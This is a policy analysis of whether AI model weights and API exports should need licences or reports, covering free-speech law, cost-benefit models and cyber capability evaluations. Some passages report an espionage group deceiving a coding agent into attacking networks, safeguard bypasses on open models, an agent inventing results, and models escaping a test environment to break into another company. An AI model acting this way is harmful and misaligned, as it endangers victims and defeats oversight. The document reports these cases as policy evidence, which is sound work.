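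In a comment carried by LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger called his own case the leading one on programs as speech. People who cite *Bernstein* as proof that the government can't license the publication of code are relying on an opinion with no legal force. *Junger* is still good law, but it gives a developer less protection, because a government can win under intermediate scrutiny. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because of what the program did.

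Files that machines use to make guns are probably a closer parallel to weights than Snuffle is, since people seldom read either. The company Defense Distributed sued the State Department for requiring it to get approval before posting such files online. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the requirement during the lawsuit, citing the risk to national security, and did not decide whether the files were speech.

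### The argument over weights

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are functional. People write source code partly to explain things to one another, whereas weights are billions of numbers that instruct a machine, and even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing by reading them. In a later Lawfare article, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that a training program, not a person, produces the numbers. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise conclude that distributing weights is conduct, not speech.

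The best reply comes from Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. A digital photograph is also a file of numbers that nobody can read without software, and it is still speech. Paradis argues that a language model embodies expression because developers build it from other people's writing and choose which writing to include. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court said that curating other people's speech is expressive, even when a company does it with algorithms. Paradis would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

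The comparison with a photograph is imperfect, because an image file always produces the same picture, while a model can argue either side of almost any question. *Moody* may also help defenders of a licence requirement. *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, finds several justices doubtful that an AI system merely extends its user's will, and says it is uncertain whether the First Amendment will block even onerous AI rules.

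EFF, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, argues that weights are like source code and opposes export controls on language models because "code is still speech". A joint comment to the Commerce Department, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and the software organisation Mozilla, warned that such controls might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Researchers publish weights so that others can study them and check results. Rozenshtein replies, using an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that a padlock isn't speech, even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works. The *Bernstein* panel also protected source code specifically because people read it, which makes weights look more like the object code it left aside. A licence requirement for weights alone would still let researchers publish their papers and training code.

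The government's reason for the rule may matter more than what kind of file it covers. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that a restriction aimed at dangerous capabilities targets what weights do rather than what they express, and that courts have upheld such restrictions even on source code. This argument is persuasive for a rule based on training compute or a test of hacking ability, but would be much less so if officials could refuse a licence because they disliked a model's political answers. Paradis describes Chinese regulators auditing models for approved views, and an American rule with a vague standard could allow something similar.

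The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees little room for federal regulation of open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime either way. This is a sensible precaution for a regulator, because adding safeguards in advance is less burdensome than having a court strike down the whole regime.

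### Testing the regimes against Freedman

The usual list of safeguards comes from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case. Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors, who by the state's own admission would have approved it. The Court reversed his conviction and set three conditions for such a scheme:

- **Short deadlines.** Officials must decide within a brief, fixed period, and can hold up the speech only briefly before a court rules.
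- **The burden on the government.** To stop the speech, officials must go to court and prove their case.
- **Prompt court review.** A judge must reach a final decision quickly.

These conditions might not all apply to weights. In 2002 the Court held that a city did not have to meet them when requiring permits for events in a park, because officials weren't judging what anyone said. The Court still required clear standards and access to a court. The government would argue that a compute threshold is also neutral about content.

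| Requirement before publishing | Short deadline? | Burden on the government? | Prompt court review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual export licence | No, because referral to the President can extend the 90 days | No | No guarantee |
| Notice with a wait, as for less powerful chips | Yes, 25 days for a first answer | No, because BIS can then require a licence | No guarantee |
| Plain report, filed on publication | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

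An ordinary export licence has most of the faults that Fletcher found in 1999. The 90-day rule is still in the regulations, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS decisions from the usual procedures for court challenges, though a developer could still bring a constitutional claim. An is-informed letter forbidding publication would be even harder to defend, because it takes effect at once and does not have to follow published criteria.

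Requiring notice and a waiting period comes closer to what free speech law allows, but the waiting period is still a prior restraint. The encryption rules fit that law better than the chip scheme does, because officials can't block an export simply by not replying. Neither scheme requires the government to go to court when it objects.

A notice requirement could satisfy *Freedman* with a few changes. The developer might give officials the weights and its test results 30 days before release. If officials objected, they would have to ask a judge within that period to block the release and show, for instance, that the model could write attack code beyond what published models can produce. The judge would have a fixed time to decide, and the developer could publish if officials or the judge missed their deadline. If officials lost, they would need a few days to appeal before the release, since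 an appeal would be useless once the files were online.

Such a scheme would be demanding for the government. Some tests of dangerous abilities take weeks, and the evidence may be classified, so the judge would need a way to examine it in private. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could publish, whereas under an ordinary licence officials could refuse permission.

### When a report is compelled speech

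A reporting requirement alone avoids prior restraint, but it compels developers to speak, which the First Amendment also restricts. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may be unconstitutional for this reason.

Courts are lenient when the government requires a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells. The Supreme Court set this lenient standard in *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply it to a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion tell patients about state services that included abortion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of another California law, which made social media companies report to the state how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation.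 The court treated those reports as compelled opinions on controversial subjects.

The training compute, a hash of the weights and the address of the download page are facts, so a duty to report them should be fairly safe from a free speech challenge. A duty to explain how the model might endanger society would be easier to challenge, especially if the government published the answers. A reporting duty would also become a licence requirement if developers couldn't publish until an official had accepted their report.

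### Private transfers and paid access

The case for free speech protection is strongest when a developer publishes weights for everyone. A developer that sends a copy to a contractor in Frankfurt is delivering a commercial asset under a contract rather than addressing the public, so a licence requirement for that transfer has a much weaker connection to expression. Two researchers who exchange weights to discuss them would have a better claim to protection than a company supplying a data centre.

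With paid API access, the dispute is about the model's answers, not its weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects these answers because Americans have a right to receive information and because developers make editorial choices when they train a model. Salib (2024), by contrast, argues that there is no protected speaker because a model's answers express neither the developer's thoughts nor the user's. He accepts that courts would still review rules on tools people use to speak, though less strictly.

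Even on Barthold's view, a licence requirement for foreign customers is easier to defend than one for publishing weights, because it leaves Americans free to use the model. The Supreme Court also held in 2020 that foreign organisations acting abroad have no First Amendment rights. But a restriction on foreigners can also cut off Americans, as happened in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone. A customer's challenge under the export control statute ended without a ruling.

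That episode also weakens one argument for licensing published weights. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, but argues that most of them don't need the weights because they use models in the cloud. If the government can also cut off cloud access at short notice, a user with a downloaded copy keeps access that a cloud customer could lose, and a court would have more reason to protect the publication of weights.

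## When does a licence prevent more harm than a report?

American free speech law mainly limits what the government can demand before a developer publishes model weights. It leaves officials freer to choose between requiring a licence and requiring a report when a company sends weights to one customer or sells API access abroad. The better choice for those exports depends partly on how much harm each requirement prevents and what it costs.

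*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares safety regulation, which controls a risky activity in advance, with liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards. Licensing resembles safety regulation, while self-reporting is closer to liability because the exporter decides whether to export and faces a penalty if that decision was wrong, although the report also gives officials a better chance of discovering the mistake.

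### Permission, liability and confession

Shavell names four factors that decide between the two. One is whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk. A developer usually knows its model better than officials do, but officials may have intelligence about a buyer that the developer lacks.

The advantage of a licence over a report also depends on whether the firm could pay for the harm. Suppose a firm with $2 million in assets plans an export that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $1 million. But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $20,000, and it has no financial reason to spend $50,000 on a check that would remove the whole risk.

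One remaining factor is the chance that nobody sues, which favours licensing. A hospital that loses its patient records to hackers may never learn which model they used or who exported it. The other is the cost of administration, which is lower under liability because a licensing agency has to examine every application, while a court hears only cases where something has gone wrong.

Irreversibility, which Shavell doesn't list, strengthens the case for licensing because a penalty can't retrieve an exported file. Licensing is therefore most attractive when the harm would be large or permanent, the firm couldn't pay for it, and officials can tell a dangerous export from an ordinary one. Reporting is more attractive when the harm is modest or reversible, the exporter knows more than the officials, and harmless exports greatly outnumber harmful ones. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability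 and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that combining liability with regulation generally works better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and firms can escape paying for harm.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to a model of law enforcement. Suppose officials catch one violator in ten and fine those they catch $1 million each. A violator who stays quiet pays $100,000 on average. If officials accept slightly less than that from anyone who confesses, confessing becomes cheaper, deterrence hardly changes, and officials save the cost of detecting those who confess. Violators who confess also bear less risk, because their penalty is certain.

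American export penalties offer a weaker incentive to disclose. BIS roughly halves the base penalty for a violation that the company discloses, so a company that cared only about the expected fine would disclose only if it thought it had more than about a 50% chance of being caught. Companies may still disclose because they fear prosecution or the loss of their export privileges.

The model also fits confessions better than it fits routine export reports, which mostly list lawful sales. A company that knows its customer is a front for an army won't report that. Officials can use routine reports to find such a company only if they can compare the reports with another source, such as the customer's own records.

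### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose companies make 1,000 exports, of which 10 are harmful, and each harmful export causes a loss of L dollars. A licence requirement stops 6 of the 10 and costs $5,000 in paperwork, delay and lost sales for each of the 990 lawful exports. A reporting duty stops 2 and costs $500 for each lawful export.

The total costs are:

licence: 4L + (990 × 0.5) = 4L + 495

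reporting: 8L + (990 × 0.05) = 8L + 49.5

The licence is better if 4L is more than 445.5, which means that L must exceed about 111, or $1.1 million. If half the recipients stopped under either regime find an equal substitute, the licence prevents only three losses and reporting only one. L must then exceed about 223. In general, the licence is better if:

L > extra cost to lawful exports ÷ (extra harmful exports stopped × share of recipients without an equal substitute)

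| Change to the original example | L must exceed about |
|---|---|
| None | 111 |
| Reporting stops no harmful exports | 74 |
| Half the recipients find an equal substitute | 223 |
| The licence stops 3 harmful exports instead of 6 | 446 |
| The licence costs each lawful export 2 instead of 0.5 | 483 |
| Only 1 export in 1,000 is harmful, and each regime is as likely as before to stop it | 1,124 |

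How rare harmful exports are makes the largest difference in the table. When they are rarer, officials have fewer losses to prevent, but nearly every lawful exporter still pays for a licence. This favours requiring licences only for a narrow group of exports in which harm is more common.

L is also an average. If nine harmful exports cause losses of 10 each and the tenth causes a loss of 2,000, the average is 209 and the licence seems worthwhile, but almost all of its benefit depends on whether officials stop the tenth export. A licensing office that caught the six easiest cases and missed the serious one would stop most of the harmful exports but prevent very little harm.

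### Whether anyone can undo the export

A developer can cut off an API customer but can't recall weights once it has shared them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that publishing weights permanently ends the developer's ability to watch for misuse and improve the safeguards. A contractor with a private copy has promised to protect it, but if the files leak, the developer is in the same position as if it had published them.

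Suppose the exports in the example are API sales, and the developer halves the loss from each harmful sale by cutting the customer off. Harmful sales that get past the licence now cause a total loss of 2L, and those that get past reporting cause a total loss of 4L. The threshold for L rises from 111 to about 223. The actual reduction in loss depends on how quickly someone notices the misuse.

For model weights, the example probably overstates the harm that licensing would prevent, because it assumes that each harmful export causes a separate loss, whereas recipients can share weights. If licensing has an independent 60 per cent chance of stopping each of ten harmful transfers, the chance that it stops all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If any recipient that obtained the weights would share them with the others, licensing would almost certainly fail to keep the model from them.

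With only two attempted transfers, the chance of stopping both is 36 per cent. Licensing is therefore more useful for a model that the developer sends to a few places than for one that hundreds of contractors hold. Even if some transfers succeed, each refusal would still prevent a separate loss if recipients keep their copies to themselves, as a spy agency might.

Officials can reverse a refusal more easily than an export. If they later learn that a buyer is harmless, they can grant the licence, though the exporter may have lost the sale. This is a good reason to refuse a doubtful transfer of weights while officials investigate, but a much weaker reason to refuse API access.

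### How soon recipients can find a substitute

Refusing a licence keeps a capability from a recipient only if they can't get it elsewhere. Foreign customers who can't use the best American closed models usually turn to open-weight models. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable ones.

Recent estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the closed ones. For leading open models, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, which Amazon had published two days earlier, was 177 days behind. A licence requirement that stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo would have done little good, since anyone could already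 download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was stronger by this measure.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the hacking ability of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In May, Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) had put the gap in general ability at four months, based on the average of results since January.

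The gap isn't always wider for hacking, though. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found the June model GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models from December 2025 in overall ability and from February 2026 in cyber ability. That puts it about six months behind overall but only four in cyber.

It is also unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI measured a gap in cyber ability of six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025, and four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Over a similar period, Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose slightly, from about three months to four.

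All these figures depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private ones. It also says that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults may make the models look worse than they are. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, but that matters little for export control because foreign customers couldn't have bought those models.

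### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a more concrete picture than a gap measured in months, which doesn't show what an attacker would have to do without. The two institutes published the assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service and before Moonshot published the weights.

One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Each model had to turn the flaws into working exploits and earned credit for the stages it reached. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

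The other test simulated a company network of about 20 machines, which an attacker had to cross in 32 steps. The institutes estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven. The network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate way in, so the successful run shows only that Kimi K3 could take over a small, badly protected system after being given initial access.

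The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. This is the right comparison for an export of weights, but an ordinary API customer would find these closed models less helpful for hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A licence requirement for API access therefore denies would-be attackers a smaller advantage over Kimi K3 than the scores suggest.

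The July result was also soon out of date. On 29 September, Anthropic's researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 had a strong ability to build complete exploits by itself. Using simple techniques, they bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding fits other evidence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

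So a refused recipient usually only has to wait for a substitute. If it would have used the model for two years at a steady rate of harm, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, the refusal prevents a quarter of the loss. In the worked example, L would then have to exceed about 446.

The delay can prevent more harm than its length suggests if defenders use it to find and fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues say the partners who got early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a licence helps in this way only if it gives defenders access, including those abroad, without also giving it to attackers. The Firefox result also shows that a fix doesn't protect users until they install it.

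### What chip smuggling says about licences

No public data show how well licences stop harmful exports of model weights, because the only American licence rule for weights never took effect. The nearest evidence comes from AI chips. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. American prosecutors had broken up the network by December 2025.

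At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. If each had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of it, the chips could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about 18 days. One network could therefore make a real difference to a laboratory, though its chips would take about a year and a half to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the American and Chinese thresholds.

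The smugglers avoided the licensing process by lying about the destination. If they had only had to report the export, they could have filed a false report or none. Careful review can't catch an exporter who never applies, so licensing depends on the same customs checks, informants and investigations that a reporting regime would need.

The chip licences had some effect despite smuggling. Smugglers have to pay middlemen and risk prison, and a buyer who needs tens of thousands of matching chips in one data centre can't easily assemble them from hidden shipments. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Even with an exact figure, we wouldn't know how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

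Gomes also treats DeepSeek's success in January 2025 as evidence that restrictions can't prevent capable models, but it is weaker evidence against licensing than it seems. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the base for its R1 model, on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to stay under the American limits and could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. The case shows that officials first set the limit too loosely, which can happen under either licensing or self-reporting.

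Weights would be much easier to smuggle than chips, and one copy is enough. A buyer who loses half a shipment of chips to inspectors gets half the computing power, but a buyer who loses one of two copies of a model still gets the whole model. Evidence from chip smuggling therefore probably overstates how well a licence would stop someone determined to move weights. It probably also understates the effect on honest companies, which would either apply for a licence or not export.

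### An attack that needed no copy

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how misuse can happen through a service on general sale. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group built its own control software around Anthropic's commercial coding agent and passed the work off to the model as defensive security testing. The agent looked for weaknesses, stole login details, moved through victims' networks and sorted the stolen data. People stepped in at only a few decision points.

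The group's targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and it broke into a small number of them. It mostly used ordinary open-source programs. It had to check the agent's work because the model sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented results.

A licence for exports of weights would have made no difference, because no weights left Anthropic. A licence for foreign API access might have, but Anthropic already didn't offer its models in China. The group had got past the company's checks, so a licence that relied on them would probably have failed too. A duty to report customers' names would have given the government whatever false names the group had used.

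Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 by watching how the accounts behaved, then banned the accounts and warned victims over about ten days. This is evidence for the kind of reporting Anthropic later promised the Commerce Department, which covers misuse rather than customer lists. But the warnings came after the group had entered some networks, and banning the accounts didn't recover the stolen data. If a future model could do as much damage in an hour as this one did in weeks, monitoring would be a poor substitute for deciding in advance who can use it.

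### Do reports only document a loss?

Supporters of licensing can fairly say that a report filed after a company has sent model weights abroad only records the transfer and cannot prevent it. The same is true of a report filed on the morning of the transfer, unless the law also makes the exporter wait before sending the weights.

A report can prevent more harm where the exporter must deal with the customer again. In the SAP case, for example, an honest report of the first transfer to Iran would have let officials stop most of the thousands that followed. API access is similar, because each day's use needs the developer's cooperation. A waiting period can also make a report nearly as good as a licence application, as BIS's 25-day notice for less powerful chips does. If model weights are transferred once, with no waiting period, a report can't prevent that loss, though it may help investigators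 find the next bad exporter.

### Do licences push users to uncontrolled models?

Gomes makes the opposite complaint, that licensing pushes users towards models nobody monitors. Users already have a financial reason to switch. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models it tested, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI.

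In the worked example, suppose again that each regime stops some recipients and half of those switch to another model. If they do one and a half times as much harm with that model, because no developer is watching, the licence is better only if L exceeds about 446. If they do twice as much harm, losses are 10L under both regimes, and the licence only adds cost.

Attackers who want to avoid monitoring can use open-weight models whether or not closed ones need a licence. The group behind the 2025 campaign chose a monitored American service when, by AISI's measure, open models were six to ten months behind closed ones at hacking. It apparently thought the better model was worth the risk of being caught, so refusing it a licence would have taken away that advantage. As the gap narrows, more attackers may choose open models, which would make both licensing and monitoring less effective.

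The complaint that licensing pushes buyers to foreign suppliers is more convincing for ordinary customers. A foreign bank that waits months for a licence may install a Chinese model and keep it, even after officials approve the American one. Licensing would push fewer of these customers away if officials approved them quickly and kept long reviews for buyers they had reason to suspect.

### The missing numbers

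Researchers have measured the capability gap fairly well, but not how many refused recipients switch to another model or how much harm they do with it. Nobody has measured what share of model exports are harmful, what share of the harmful ones a licence or a report would stop, or the average loss from a harmful export. Public records can be misleading about the share stopped. For instance, the EU's count of refused exports doesn't show how many of them were dangerous or how many dangerous exports went ahead.

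The loss is hard to estimate even after an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so attackers might have succeeded without the model, but more slowly. Some harm also involves no export, so neither an export licence nor an export report would prevent it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

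Governments could estimate the share of harmful exports by investigating a random sample instead of only the suspicious cases. If inspectors examined 300 exports and found no harmful ones, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true share was below 1 in 100, the rate in the worked example. To show with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 1,000, they would have to examine about 3,000 and find none harmful. At that lower rate, the loss would have to be about ten times as large for a licence to be worthwhile. Inspectors would also have to recognise harmful exports, which is hard if the buyer hasn't yet used the model.

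## What do licences and reports cost companies and their countries?

The worked example used assumed costs of $5,000 per lawful export for a licence and $500 for a report. Real figures are available for some of the underlying costs.

An export rule can cost a company money in four ways. Its staff spend time on paperwork, it waits for an answer, it loses sales to buyers who are refused or won't wait, and it loses customers who fear that a government will cut off their supply. Reporting always takes staff time, but it usually imposes much less of the other three costs than licensing does.

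| Cost | Individual licence | Notice with a wait | Report after the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | An application for each deal or group of deals | A notice for each customer | A report for each product or period |
| Delay | Uncertain; 62 days on average in the United States in 2025 | Usually fixed, at 25 or 30 days | None |
| Lost sales | Refused buyers, and buyers who won't wait | Fewer, unless officials object | Mainly customers the exporter avoids out of caution |
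| Fear of a cut-off | High if officials can refuse or withdraw permission freely | Lower | Lower, though officials can often suspend the permission |

### Paperwork

BIS's *Simple Network Application Process and Multipurpose Application Form* estimates that an application takes 49 minutes to fill in with substantial supporting documents and 17 minutes without any. A request for BIS to classify a product takes 109 minutes with documents. The 78,360 submissions each year take an estimated 38,826 hours in total, which costs exporters about $1.5 million at $38 an hour.

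A report can take longer than a licence application. BIS estimates that each encryption sales report takes 20 hours, enough time to complete about 24 applications with substantial documents. The report therefore saves time only if it replaces at least 25 applications. A network equipment maker with hundreds of customers would save a lot of time, but a developer that sends model weights to three data centres would not. BIS's estimate for the annual self-classification report is less than an hour and a half, so that report saves time if it replaces just two applications.

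These estimates can't include much beyond the form itself. The 38,826 hours equal the working time of about 19 full-time employees nationwide. Yet *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS in early 2026, found full-time compliance staff at 94 per cent of the 31 exporters that gave substantive answers, so those firms alone employ more than 19. Their staff also classify products, screen customers and keep records, but companies must do that work under self-reporting too. The official average has hardly changed since BIS (2021) gave it as 29.6 minutes, and nobody commented when the agency invited views on its estimates in December 2023.

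Under self-reporting, the exporter also bears the risk of misjudging the rules. That risk has grown, since civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Companies can reduce it by asking officials for guidance. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, 4,755 more than the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. But *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes BIS as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, and in the CSIS survey only 8 per cent of respondents called the agency "very responsive".

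### Delay

In fiscal year 2023, BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in an average of 38 days each and denied 2 per cent of them, according to the shipping news site MarineLink. The average rose to 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications. The low denial rate means that most of the delay probably falls on exports that BIS ends up allowing, but it may also mean that companies don't apply when they expect a denial.

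Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, blamed the current leadership for the increase from 38 days to 62. According to BIS's figures, nearly all of the increase had happened by the end of 2024, before that leadership arrived. BIS also points out that 62 days is well within the 90 days the law allows, and that the autumn 2025 government shutdown slowed reviews.

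The average may leave out the worst delays, though, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. If BIS decided 90 of 100 applications in 40 days each and left the other 10 undecided for a year, it would report an average of 40 days. The average wait for all 100 would already be more than 72 days. Warren asked BIS how many applications it had received as well as how many it had processed, which would help show the size of the backlog.

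Companies report much longer waits than BIS does. In the CSIS survey, 56 per cent said their average review took more than 180 days, and a third said it took 300 days or more. About two-thirds of the respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and those with bad experiences had more reason to answer. The official average covers everything BIS licenses, including firearms and oilfield equipment, so both figures could be right. Firms that listed China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, but there were only seven others.

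Staff losses probably contributed to the delays. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026, found that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 per cent, since 2024, and that at least 15 licensing officers had left. Sources told Bloomberg that officers had to stop processing licences for a time in early 2025, and that Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence. A person familiar with the agency's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog and said applications had fallen by 15 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If so, lower demand explains much of the drop in processed licences.

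The staffing problem began before these departures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016 despite a growing workload, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress for 370 more enforcement positions but only 38 for technical experts in the unit that handles licensing, and said those 38 would support enforcement.

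Licensing can be faster, as in Britain. The UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary* reports that officials closed 66 per cent of standard applications in their newer licensing system within 20 working days in early 2026, and 92 per cent within 60. The comparison is rough because the two countries license different mixes of goods and measure time differently.

A two-month wait matters more for an AI model than for a machine tool, because the developer may have a better model by the time the licence arrives. Delays can also affect hiring. In a July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade group, 35 per cent of respondents complained of slow deemed-export licences for foreign employees. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading American AI laboratories are foreign-born. If a licence rule for models didn't exempt employees,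 it could therefore delay the developers' own research.

### Lost sales

Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 73 per cent of companies in the business council's survey had lost sales to Chinese competitors because of licence delays, and 55 per cent had lost sales to other foreign competitors. For 36 per cent, the losses came to at least tens of millions of dollars. For 82 per cent, foreign suppliers offered comparable alternatives to the items awaiting licences.

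The survey had 31 respondents, but fewer seem to have answered these questions. All four percentages are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests 11 or 22 answers. If there were 11, the 36 per cent would be four companies. The respondents also have an interest in looser controls, and nobody checked their figures. CSIS's respondents came through industry associations too, but its survey separates delayed exports from lost ones. Of those who disclosed a figure, 76 per cent had more than $10 million in exports waiting for licences, while 54 per cent of respondents said they had lost business or contracts. Delayed exports may still go ahead, so counting them all as lost would overstate the loss.

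American commercial satellites are the best-known case of an industry that moved to stricter licensing. In the late 1990s Congress became concerned that two American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. In March 1999 it moved the licensing of communications satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which treated them as munitions. According to industry figures, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from about 63 per cent in the late 1990s to about 42 per cent by the mid-2000s. In a government survey, American space companies said the rules had cost them about $590 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

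At the same time, the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s reduced orders, and European manufacturers were improving with government support. Customers order only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can change a country's share. Congress allowed the controls to be loosened in January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's list in November 2014. By then, the American share was already back above half, according to industry figures, so the looser rules can't explain that recovery.

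The stronger evidence is that a French competitor, now called Thales Alenia Space, sold satellites without American parts, which customers could launch on cheap Chinese rockets without an American licence. It advertised them as "ITAR-free", after the American munitions rules. Customers chose these satellites partly because no American official could block the launch. A foreign software company could offer the same advantage by building on an open-weight model instead of an American API.

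Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three colleagues (2024) used a better design to study controls on Chinese customers. They compared American companies that supplied Chinese firms placed under export controls with similar companies. After the controls were announced, the suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected, which cut their combined market value by about $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They became more likely to end relationships with other Chinese customers, including some not under controls, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones elsewhere.

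The comparison removes only influences that affected all the companies equally. Officials often announced controls during wider trade disputes, and investors may have marked down the suppliers because they expected Chinese retaliation or more controls. The $130 billion is also a change in what investors thought the companies were worth, not a sum of lost sales. The study measures the effect of restricting sales to particular customers, which is close to a ban, so it provides little evidence about the cost of a licence that officials usually grant, and even less about the cost of a report.

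Retaliation can also hurt companies that export nothing under the rule. In autumn 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to listed companies' subsidiaries. Days later, China limited exports of rare earth magnets, partly citing that extension. In Zheng's survey, 27 per cent of respondents linked licensing delays to Chinese retaliation in their own sector, though companies can't easily know why Beijing held up an approval.

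### Customers who fear a cut-off

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic affected two models for less than three weeks, so the sales lost then were probably a small part of the harm it caused. Critics worry more that foreign customers will stop relying on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the businesses and governments that lost access had no contractual remedy.

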